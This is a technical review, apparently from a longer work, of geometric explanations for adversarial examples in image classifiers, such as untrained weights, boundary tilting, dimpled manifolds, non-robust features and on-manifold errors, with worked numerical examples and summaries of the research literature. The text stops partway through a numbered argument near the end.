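Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 999 are always zero. A linear classifier computes the score w·x and chooses the +1 class if the score is positive.

Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them against the gradient of the training loss. With labels y of +1 and −1 and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), the gradient with respect to the weights is

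−y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

This is the input x multiplied by a number. Every update is therefore a combination of training inputs. Those inputs are zero in the last 999 coordinates, so training changes only the first weight and leaves the other 999 at their initial values.

If the first weight reaches 2 and the initial weights have a standard deviation of s, the distance from either class to the boundary is about

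2 / √(4 + 999s²)

This comes to 0.53 for s = 0.1 and 0.21 for s = 0.3. Along the data axis, the boundary is 1 away in both cases. It crosses that axis in the middle of the gap, and the rest of it lies off the axis, where the source produces no data. Low-density separation therefore holds about as fully as it can, yet a short step in the right direction changes the predicted class. When s is 0.3, an attacker who can alter every coordinate can do this by changing each one by at most 0.0083.

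These values of s are larger than usual. A common rule gives each initial weight a variance of 1/d for d inputs, which would make s 0.032 and the distance 0.89. But image vectors have larger norms than the vectors in this example. If the classes were at ±31.6, the norm of a vector with 1,000 entries of size 1, a first weight of 0.063 would give a score of 2. The boundary would then be 31.6 away along the data axis but only 2.0 away in the nearest direction.

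Longer training moves the boundary away from the data, but slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the score grows. With the classes at ±1 and a step size of 0.1, the first weight takes about 84 steps to rise from 0 to 2 and about 220,000 to reach 10. For s = 0.3, the boundary distance grows from 0.21 to 0.73 as the weight rises from 2 to 10, although the classifier already labeled all the data correctly at 2.

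Weight decay is much faster because it shrinks all the weights, including those that the data never affect. Suppose the objective includes the penalty 0.03‖w‖², which balances the training loss when the first weight is about 2. Each step multiplies the other weights by 0.994. After 500 steps they have shrunk to 5% of their initial size, and the boundary distance for s = 0.3 is 0.97.

### The same effect in two-layer networks

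*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Each of the m hidden neurons calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The data lie on a flat subspace with ℓ normal directions in a d-dimensional space. Training changes only the first layer, and each neuron's weights again keep their initial values in the normal directions.

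At any point on the data subspace, the network's output then has a slope in the normal directions of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with high probability, where k is the number of neurons that are active at that point. If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are normal, the slope is at least about 0.5. Training practically stops once the scores reach a moderate size, so a perturbation much shorter than the image itself may be enough to cancel the score.

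Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, because a steep slope at one point does not guarantee that a decision boundary is near. The perturbation raises the input to every neuron that favours the other class and lowers the input to the rest. Its direction is the same for every image, apart from the sign.

This second proof needs far more normal directions than hidden neurons. With the 3,050 or so normal directions estimated for CIFAR-10, it covers networks of about eight neurons, a restriction they attribute to their method of proof. But they also saw the effect in larger, three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in the normal directions but hardly changed its distance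 within the data subspace.

Real photographs do not lie on a flat subspace. On a curved manifold, a direction normal at one image may be tangent at another, and training on the second image then changes the weights in that direction. Photographs also vary a little in almost every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% spread over the other 2,856. They leave extending their analysis to curved manifolds as an open problem.

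### How little of the surrounding space the examples cover

A classifier that withstands every L2 perturbation up to ε must be correct at every point within ε of the data manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has few. Adversarial training relies on balls around the training examples, which cover little of this tube when the codimension is high. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a bound on the fraction they cover.

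Take a flat square sheet with sides of length 20 and 225 examples on a regular grid. Balls of radius 1 around the examples cover the whole sheet. Their bound on the share of the radius-1 tube that the balls cover works out as

(2π/d) × (225/400)

This falls from 29% in 12 dimensions to 3.5% in 102 and 0.7% in 502, because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer surface. With 500 normal directions, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9986 from the sheet, and at that distance a ball of radius 1 covers a disc with a radius of only 0.05.

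A classifier can still be right outside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier usually is when examples are dense, because the region closest to each example extends far in the directions normal to the manifold. Networks seem to divide the space differently. Salvatore and colleagues found that the regions networks confidently assign to a class have far more dimensions than the corresponding human concepts.

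Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the role of codimension by placing two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the dimension grew. However, the added coordinates were zero for every example, so the weights attached to them received no gradient. These untrained weights could explain the result just as well as sparse coverage could.

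Their experiment with adversarial training is more informative, because the perturbed examples leave the manifold and therefore train those weights. The networks were trained on data from two parallel sheets, with perturbations of length up to 1. Shorter perturbations still fooled them, and the length needed to do so fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the number of examples from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498 improved robustness at the same codimension, as the coverage argument predicts.

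A boundary far from the data can also be more complicated than one close to it. The boundary of a network with the hidden neurons described above consists of flat pieces. If the circles have radii 1 and 3, a triangle can separate them, but some part of it must come within 1/3 of one circle. Staying at least 0.9 from both takes at least eight sides. The simpler boundary is enough to fit the data, so training need not produce the more complicated one.

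### Tilted boundaries

Real images vary slightly in many directions, so most weights receive some gradient. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) showed that a linear boundary can still lie very close to such data without losing accuracy. According to Machado and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin proposed this explanation because they found Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up "insufficient" and "unconvincing".

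Suppose two classes have means of +1 and −1 on a horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the vertical axis, both classes have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A vertical boundary through the middle is a distance of 1 from each mean and misclassifies 0.04% of points.

Now tilt the boundary by an angle t. Its distance from each mean is cos t, and its error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

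1 / √(0.3² + (0.01 × tan t)²)

At a tilt of 84.3 degrees, where tan t is 10, the distance from the boundary to the means has fallen from 1 to 0.10, but the error has risen only to 0.08%. If the vertical standard deviation were 0.001, the boundary could come within 0.01 of the means at the same error. As the vertical variation shrinks towards zero, the boundary can get arbitrarily close to the means without increasing the error. The untrained weights in the 1,000-dimensional example tilt the boundary in directions where the variation is exactly zero.

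A boundary may tilt because of its initial weights or because the classifier overfits. If a few training examples are on the wrong side of an upright boundary but happen to differ slightly from the other class in some low-variance direction, a large weight in that direction corrects them. Tanay and Griffin found that very weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples in this way. Very strong regularisation minimised the problem by moving the classifier towards one that chooses the class with the nearest average image. That average may represent a class poorly, so such regularisation can reduce accuracy.

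*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes this tilt. Because the loss gradient is usually perpendicular to the boundary, removing the tilt would make the gradient lie along the image manifold and keep adversarial examples close to the manifold. Overfitting is not the only possible source of the tilt.

### The dimpled manifold model

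Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended this kind of explanation to curved boundaries. They trained a network on two classes of points, red and blue, in clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between clusters. It passed slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones, crossing the sheet only between clusters.

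In the dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary first moves quickly towards the data manifold because misclassified examples pull it towards them. It then slowly develops shallow dimples around the clusters. This second phase is easier when the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because shallower dimples are then enough and they require less bending between neighbouring clusters. If the score changes by G per unit of distance from the boundary in that direction, a dimple of depth D gives the cluster a score of GD. A score of 5 needs a depth of 0.5 when G is 10 but only 0.05 when G is 100. However, the depth of a dimple is also roughly the distance from the examples to the boundary, so shallow dimples leave the examples close to it.

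In this model, adversarial perturbations usually look like noise because the shortest path to the decision boundary leads straight off the data manifold, not towards real images of the other class. Robustness can also reduce accuracy, because adversarial training has to deepen the dimples in the boundary, and the sharper bends between them may miss small clusters.

Nobody can plot the boundary for CIFAR-10, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from test images while a ResNet-50 was training. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This matches the two phases, but it does not show the boundary's shape, because the distance shrinks whenever the slope of the score grows faster than the score, whichever direction the slope points. The distance was also quite small before training, as they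 acknowledge, so random initial weights may account for much of the closeness.

Another weakness is that they had to estimate the image manifold with an auto-encoder. Fine texture that the auto-encoder discards counts as off the manifold, even if it helps to predict the class. A perturbation at right angles to the estimated manifold may therefore alter informative texture.

Shamir and colleagues consider transfer the most important problem. Szegedy and colleagues had found perturbations that also fool networks trained on different data, and the dimpled manifold model does not yet explain why. In the 1,000-dimensional example with s = 0.3, the smallest successful perturbation reduces one classifier's score from 2 to 0. A second classifier trained on the same data from different random initial weights would typically still have a score of about 1.9, because its 999 untrained weights point in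 a different direction. If meaningless directions caused all adversarial examples, something else would have to make different networks treat those directions alike. Shamir and colleagues hope that the shared shape of the image manifold might do this, but they have not shown how.

### Faint patterns that predict the class

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is easier to explain if the networks have learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in real photographs but that a small perturbation can reverse. People may not notice these patterns, but training for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

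Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment, which Shamir and colleagues describe in a simplified version with photographs of cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Perturb each cat slightly until the network predicts guacamole, and each guacamole until it predicts a cat.
3. Label the perturbed photographs with these predictions, and train a new network on them alone.
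4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs.

Every picture that looked like a cat had the label "guacamole", yet the new network correctly classified a significant share of the ordinary photographs.

A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one visible coordinate is +1 for cats and −1 for guacamole, and that 1,000 faint coordinates are +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for guacamole. Starting from zero, a linear classifier learns weights in proportion to these values, say 1 for the visible coordinate and 0.05 for each faint one. The score of a cat is

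1 + 1,000 × 0.05² = 3.5

Lowering every coordinate by 0.1 barely changes the visible one but flips the sign of every faint one. The score becomes 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, so the classifier predicts guacamole. A second classifier, trained on the perturbed images and their new labels, learns weights proportional to −0.9 for the visible coordinate and 0.05 for each faint one. Its score for an ordinary cat is −0.9 + 2.5 = 1.6, which is correct because the faint coordinates together outweigh the visible one, whose weight has the wrong sign.

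The first classifier's boundary is 0.069 from every image in the L-infinity norm, whereas a boundary that used only the visible coordinate would be 1 away. The boundary is this close because the classifier uses real evidence beyond the visible coordinate, not because of untrained weights or chance. Without that evidence, the classifier would be less accurate if the visible coordinate were sometimes misleading.

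Shamir and colleagues interpret the experiment differently. On their account, the attacks push cat images below the first network's boundary and guacamole images above it. The new network fits its boundary to these displaced images and their new labels, and ends up with dimples much like the first network's. The perturbations would then reflect the first network's boundary, and the pattern in them need not exist in real photographs. They regard the two explanations as compatible.

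The experiment could also work because ordinary visible features leak into the perturbations. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that pushes a photograph of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer. The new network could then learn to associate the blue tint with planes.

In their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that overfitting and high dimensionality, and not only the data, can make networks vulnerable. They add that a network will not necessarily learn every non-robust feature in the data.

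### Classes that overlap along the manifold

When a network relies on faint patterns, it may be because the more obvious ones do not fully separate the classes. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, illustrate this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but the smallest birds have shorter wings than some insects. Checking for a beak settles these cases. Haldar and colleagues call high-variance features such as wing length on-manifold and low-variance features such as the beak off-manifold.

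On this account, vulnerability to adversarial examples starts when natural clustering fails. The classes overlap along the manifold, so the network has to use directions off it to separate them. But whether the classes overlap depends on how the manifold is defined. If it includes every feature that varies at all, birds and insects occupy separate parts of it, with a narrow gap between them.

Gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly. The loss curves most sharply in high-variance directions, and the step size has to be small enough for those. Haldar and colleagues prove, for two kinds of linear classifier, that the number of steps needed in the off-manifold directions grows with the square of the ratio of the on-manifold standard deviation to the off-manifold one. A feature with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore takes about 100 times as many steps.

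A classifier can reach 100% accuracy well before its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Suppose that wing length runs from −0.2 to 1 for birds and from −1 to 0.2 for insects, and that the beak coordinate is +0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. The classifier makes no errors once its weight on the beak coordinate is more than twice its weight on wing length. If the first weight is three times the second, the boundary is only 0.032 from the nearest bird. If it is ten times the second, the distance is 0.080, compared with a best possible distance of 0.1.

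If incomplete training is the problem, much longer training should make ordinary networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs. The training loss was almost zero after about ten epochs, but robust accuracy kept rising. It rose faster with an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions of low curvature, and reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST for L-infinity perturbations of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained for 4,000 epochs reached about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255.

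The CIFAR-10 result would be remarkable for an ordinary network, but it may not be a real improvement, because the evaluation used only projected gradient descent. Long training at almost zero loss tends to produce very large scores, which can make this attack fail without moving the boundary. Even a real improvement would not require overlapping classes, because longer training also moves the boundary away from the data in the 1,000-dimensional example, where the other directions carry no signal.

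Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images, showed no improvement. Haldar and colleagues suggest that such networks favour a different kind of margin. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. They treat the input as a matrix whose rows and columns follow a few shared patterns, and prove that normalisation can magnify a tiny perturbation that introduces a new pattern. In their construction, the magnification grows exponentially with the number of layers, even though no layer's weights can stretch their input. This growth is a worst case, since random pairs of nearby inputs did not show it.

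Soleymani and colleagues also added noise to CIFAR-10 images and classified them with a trained ResNet-56. Noise that kept to an image's existing patterns reduced accuracy much less than equally strong noise that added new ones. This fits their theory, but the noise was random rather than adversarial, and the patterns within a single image are not the same as the directions of the data manifold.

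### Predictions that distinguish the explanations

All of these explanations can account for a boundary in nearly empty space close to the data, and several could be true of the same network. They differ in which factors should change the boundary's distance from the data.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Smaller initial weights move the boundary away in unused directions without affecting clean accuracy. |
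| Sparse coverage | At the same codimension, more examples make adversarially trained networks more robust. |
| Tilting through overfitting | Stronger regularisation turns the boundary towards that of a nearest-average classifier. |
| Dimpled manifold | The boundary first approaches the whole manifold, whatever the labels, and then bends around the clusters. |
| Non-robust features | Removing the vulnerable directions from the images lowers clean accuracy, because those directions help to predict the class. |
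| Overlap along the manifold | Classes that separate clearly in high-variance directions give robust boundaries early in training. |

If unused directions were the whole problem, reducing images to their highest-variance directions before training should make networks robust. Haldar and colleagues cite two earlier attempts in which it did not. But a flat subspace that retains most of the variance in CIFAR-10 has a hundred or more dimensions, several times the estimated dimension of a single class's manifold. Many directions normal to the curved manifold would therefore remain after the reduction, and the network could still be wrong along them.

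## Where adversarial examples lie

Most explanations of why a learned boundary lies close to the data assume that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) traces this assumption to Szegedy and colleagues' original report of adversarial examples. The assumption is hard to check because nobody knows the manifold of photographs. Researchers have tested it using density estimates, artificial data whose manifold they knew, and generative models that approximate the manifold. Others have measured the regions that networks assign to each class, which doesn't require knowing the manifold.

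### Density tests and attacks that evade them

Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tried to recognise adversarial examples by their low density. Suppose that the network assigns an input x to class t, and let h(x) be the features in its last hidden layer. The detector calculates

K(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over the training images s of class t

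where σ sets how quickly the similarity between two images fades with distance. A low K(x) means that x looks unlike the training images of its predicted class.

The detector also leaves dropout on, runs the network several times on the same input and measures how much the predictions vary. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this catches inputs near regions of low confidence, where the density estimate is ineffective. Together, the two measures reached a ROC-AUC of 90% or more in some cases. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image, so guessing would score 50%.

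Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), bypassed ten detectors, including this one. On CIFAR-10, the density test failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density score than the original image. On MNIST, the test caught ordinary attacks, so they started from an ordinary adversarial example and searched for one that also had a high density score. The detector missed the resulting examples, but their distortion was 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes.

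K(x) measures the density of features, not images, which helps explain the CIFAR-10 result. As Park and colleagues observed, an attack that changes the prediction usually moves an image's features among those of the wrong class. The image can therefore have a high feature density even if it is far from the manifold.

Xiao and colleagues also cite PixelDefend, a 2017 method that used a generative model to show that adversarial examples have a low probability under the data distribution. This is closer to a test of p(x), but such models can also assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. Detection results also only describe the adversarial examples that an attack finds. An attack that looks for the shortest perturbation is not constrained to stay where data are common, so its results do not show whether errors exist there too.

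### Errors on concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. Each class lies on the surface of one of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives their radii as 1 and 1.3, with half the data on each. A classifier that separates the classes at a distance of 1.15 from the centre makes no errors, and its boundary is 0.15 from every input.

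Neural networks learned this task almost perfectly. But even when the error rate was below 1 in 10 million, most inputs were close to an error. This remained true when Gilmer and colleagues searched only on the spheres, so the errors they found there are certainly on the manifold.

Adversarial examples can arise when a classifier ignores some of the coordinates, as in a construction from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Suppose there are 500 coordinates and the classifier checks only whether the length of the first 360 is above or below 0.976. That length is typically about 1.10 on the outer sphere and 0.85 on the inner one, so the classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 10 million inputs. To fool it, an attacker takes a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the first 360 coordinates until their length is just below 0.976, and enlarges the other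 140 until the total length is 1.3 again. The point is still on the outer sphere but has moved by only about 0.21, less than the distance between the spheres.

Other patterns of error would not be much safer. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any one coordinate is usually within 0.1 of zero. Suppose the classifier errs only where the first coordinate exceeds 0.23. This region, called a spherical cap, contains about 1 in 10 million points, yet a typical point is only 0.23 from it. A cap is the best case because, by the isoperimetric inequality, any other error region of the same size has at least as many points within a given distance of it. Doubling the typical distance to 0.46 would require an error rate below 1 in 10²⁵. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for these data, robustness can improve significantly only if test error falls.

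This argument depends heavily on the manifold's dimension. On a 20-dimensional sphere, whose dimension is close to that estimated for a CIFAR-10 class, an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow a typical distance of about 1 to the nearest error. A 5% error rate, which is more realistic for images, would allow about 0.37, still a quarter of the distance between two random points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that real data may be more like a structured manifold than a uniform sphere.

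The geometry does not make errors inevitable either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest amount of data, makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack. Nearest-neighbour classification, however, fails on the outer sphere. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a random point on it is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere, so its nearest example usually has the wrong class.

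### On-manifold errors in images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for adversarial images on the data manifold. They built data with a known manifold and also used generative models to approximate the manifold of existing image collections. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but a search restricted to the manifold also found adversarial examples.

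An adversarial example on the manifold is an image that the data source might have produced. A network that misclassifies it has made an ordinary test error, which the attacker found by searching. Robustness to on-manifold attacks should therefore improve with generalisation, and Stutz and colleagues confirmed this. Training on such examples also made networks more accurate on ordinary images. Robustness to unrestricted attacks did not follow the same pattern, but for a given network, better generalisation, for example through more training data, did not reduce it. Accuracy and robustness therefore need not conflict.

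Xiao and colleagues asked how much of a network's vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. Their main attack converts an image into the coordinates of a generative model, then searches nearby coordinates for ones that generate an adversarial image. The table shows accuracy under this attack and under ordinary projected gradient descent on the pixels. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

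| Images | Training | Pixel attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their figures support this for adversarially trained networks, but the pixel attack succeeded more often on ordinary networks for MNIST and ImageNet. The comparison is also uneven. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the on-manifold attack could move by up to 0.1 in the generative model's coordinates, which can change the pixels far more.

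Vulnerability to generative attacks and vulnerability to pixel attacks seem to be largely separate. A CIFAR-10 network trained on generative attacks had 26.66% accuracy against them but only 3.21% against the pixel attack. Training on both kinds of attack raised these accuracies to 28.54% and 49.77%, respectively.

Xiao and colleagues compared L2 perturbations with equal pixel budgets, confined either to the directions in which a class's training images vary most or to those in which they vary least. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 12% with the 500 directions of most variation, 22% with the 500 of least variation, and 5.27% with all 3,072 directions. With 1,000 directions of each kind, the accuracies of an adversarially trained network were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which attack.

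This experiment compares high-variance with low-variance directions, not on-manifold with off-manifold ones. If a class's manifold has about 20 dimensions, any 500-dimensional subspace has at least about 480 dimensions normal to the manifold at a given image.

Xiao and colleagues also offer a reason why adversarial training leaves high-variance directions exposed. They studied a simplified training problem with Gaussian data, in which the learner estimates the variance in each direction. Training against ordinary attacks multiplies the estimate in a direction of variance v by

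1/2 + 1/(Lv) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lv))

where L is smaller for larger perturbations. If L is 100, the factor is 1.02 for a variance of 1 but 2.6 for a variance of 0.01. Ordinary adversarial training therefore has most of its effect in directions where the data hardly vary. Training against generative attacks multiplies the variance by the same factor in every direction along the manifold. The perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern.

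### Whether a generated image is on the manifold

A generative model's images lie on the manifold the model learned, which may differ from the real one. The results for photographs are therefore evidence about on-manifold errors only if those images also lie on the real manifold.

A continuous generative model can produce images in the gaps between separate parts of the data. These images are on the model's surface but off the data manifold. Xiao and colleagues used models that take the class as an extra input, which avoids filling the gaps between classes but not those within a class. Attacks worsen the problem because they search for the images that the classifier handles worst, which are likely to include the generative model's rare failures.

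Some generated images may also have changed class, as Kumar and colleagues found, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Giving the generative model the class makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

A classifier that relies on fine texture may misclassify a reconstruction that has lost that texture, even without an adversarial perturbation. A fair test would subtract the number of errors on unperturbed reconstructions from the number of successful attacks.

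Density would remain a problem even with a perfect model. An error on a sideways 6, for example, is on the manifold of handwritten digits but in a sparse region. The spheres avoid all of these problems because every point on them is equally likely and has a certain class.

### How much of the input space a class region fills

Salvatore and colleagues instead studied how large a region the network assigns to each class. They used their search from random noise to sample the region where a class's probability exceeds 0.9, then estimated that region's dimension with the same two methods used for real images.

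The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the sampled images along their principal directions:

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Small variations in other directions hardly affect it. With a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.001 in each of the other 3,062, the ratio is only 17. Curvature can raise it. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2, although the circle is one-dimensional.

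The nearest-neighbour method uses the ratio of the distances from an image to its second-closest and closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional manifold, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d). The median ratio should therefore be 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The sample would have to grow exponentially with d to avoid an underestimate, so the figures for class regions are only lower bounds.

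For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension was at least 500 for the region and about 20 for the images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the network's region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

A similar pattern appears in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters both had participation ratios above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528.

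These numbers describe how the samples spread out, which depends on where the search began, and are not strictly the dimension of the region. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image has a probability of 0.95 for cat, all sufficiently similar images have a probability above 0.9. The region therefore contains a small ball around that image and has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network. For ordinary networks, the search ended close to the noise it started from, and random noise varies almost equally in every direction. So a ratio of 3,060 is good evidence that the region comes close to most noise images, but weaker evidence about its overall shape.

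Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, and that the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. Distances from real images were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise. Even for the most robust networks, the regions' estimated dimension averaged about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the nearest-neighbour method. Most samples looked like noise, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These came from class regions with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

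Part of this relationship may come from the threshold. Standard networks often give real test images a probability of at least 0.95, whereas robust networks typically give the images they classify correctly a probability of 0.6 to 0.7. So a threshold of 0.9 selects ordinary images for a standard network but exceptionally clear ones for a robust network. Since nobody trained these networks to have smaller class regions, the correlation also doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

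To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. If its centre and the image are both random, the squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average radius. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for small d to about 50 for d = 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The model explains why larger regions are closer, but not why they come within range of an adversarial attack.

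### The boundary in many directions at once

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a network's predicted class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions.

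The table shows accuracy when the attacker may use only the first or only the tenth direction, with L2 perturbations up to a given length. Adversarial training used perturbations of length 0.5.

| Perturbation length | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
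| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A perturbation of 0.25 fools the ordinary network on most images even in the tenth direction. That is less than a tenth of 2.83, the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. The cap argument for a 20-dimensional sphere allowed errors to lie at a quarter of the distance between two random points. The geometry of a low-dimensional manifold therefore cannot by itself explain boundaries this close.

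The boundary also stays close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they included more directions, up to all 50. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind sharp spikes in the boundary.

If the manifold's tangent space at an image has 20 dimensions, 50 perpendicular perturbations of length 1 cannot all lie within it. Their components in the tangent space have a total squared length of at most 20, out of 50, so on average at least 60% of each perturbation's squared length is normal to the manifold. Many of these perturbations therefore lead largely off the manifold. This argument does not require locating the manifold, but it fails if the true dimension is 50 or more, which is possible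 because the estimate of 20 may be too low.

The measurements have other limits. Each search finds a short perturbation that may not be the shortest, so the boundary may be closer than measured. When sampling combinations, Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions, perhaps including many in which the boundary is far away. The results also differed on MNIST, where more than 95% of the images had fewer than 30 usable directions.

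### The effect of image resolution

Enlarging an image adds many input dimensions but little new content, so most of the added directions are probably perpendicular to the manifold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The networks covered four designs, each with ordinary training and three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

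For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest. The table converts it into a typical change per value, in steps of 1/255, and into the total L2 length of the perturbation.

| Collection | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
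| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Images from ten AI generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As resolution rises, the perturbation needed to cross the boundary changes each value less, but its total length grows, so whether the boundary comes closer depends on the measure. It does come closer relative to the distances between pictures. Enlarging two pictures from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the L2 distance between them by about 6.25, while the perturbation grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. For some ordinary networks, the total length also falls. It fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for one such network, a ResNet-50 that identifies which generator made an AI-generated image.

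Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class needed somewhat larger changes than untargeted attacks did, but the difference also shrank as resolution rose. This is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' view that an image lies close to every class region.

The study used only a gradient-based attack, so the true minimum changes may be smaller than it reports, particularly for the defended networks. Besides having more pixels, larger pictures contain fine texture that smaller ones lack, and networks may use that texture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or from the design of the networks.

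## Whether off-manifold perturbations test the assumption

Adversarial examples do not necessarily show that low-density separation is false, although they seemed at first to contradict smoothness, another basic assumption of machine learning. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the smoothness assumption behind many older classifiers "does not hold" for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin described an "adversarial examples paradox", in which classes seem well separated even though every image of one class is close to an image of another.

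### The argument against the assumption

The argument has four steps:

1. The true classes change only where inputs are rare.
2. Training puts the learned boundary in those sparse places.
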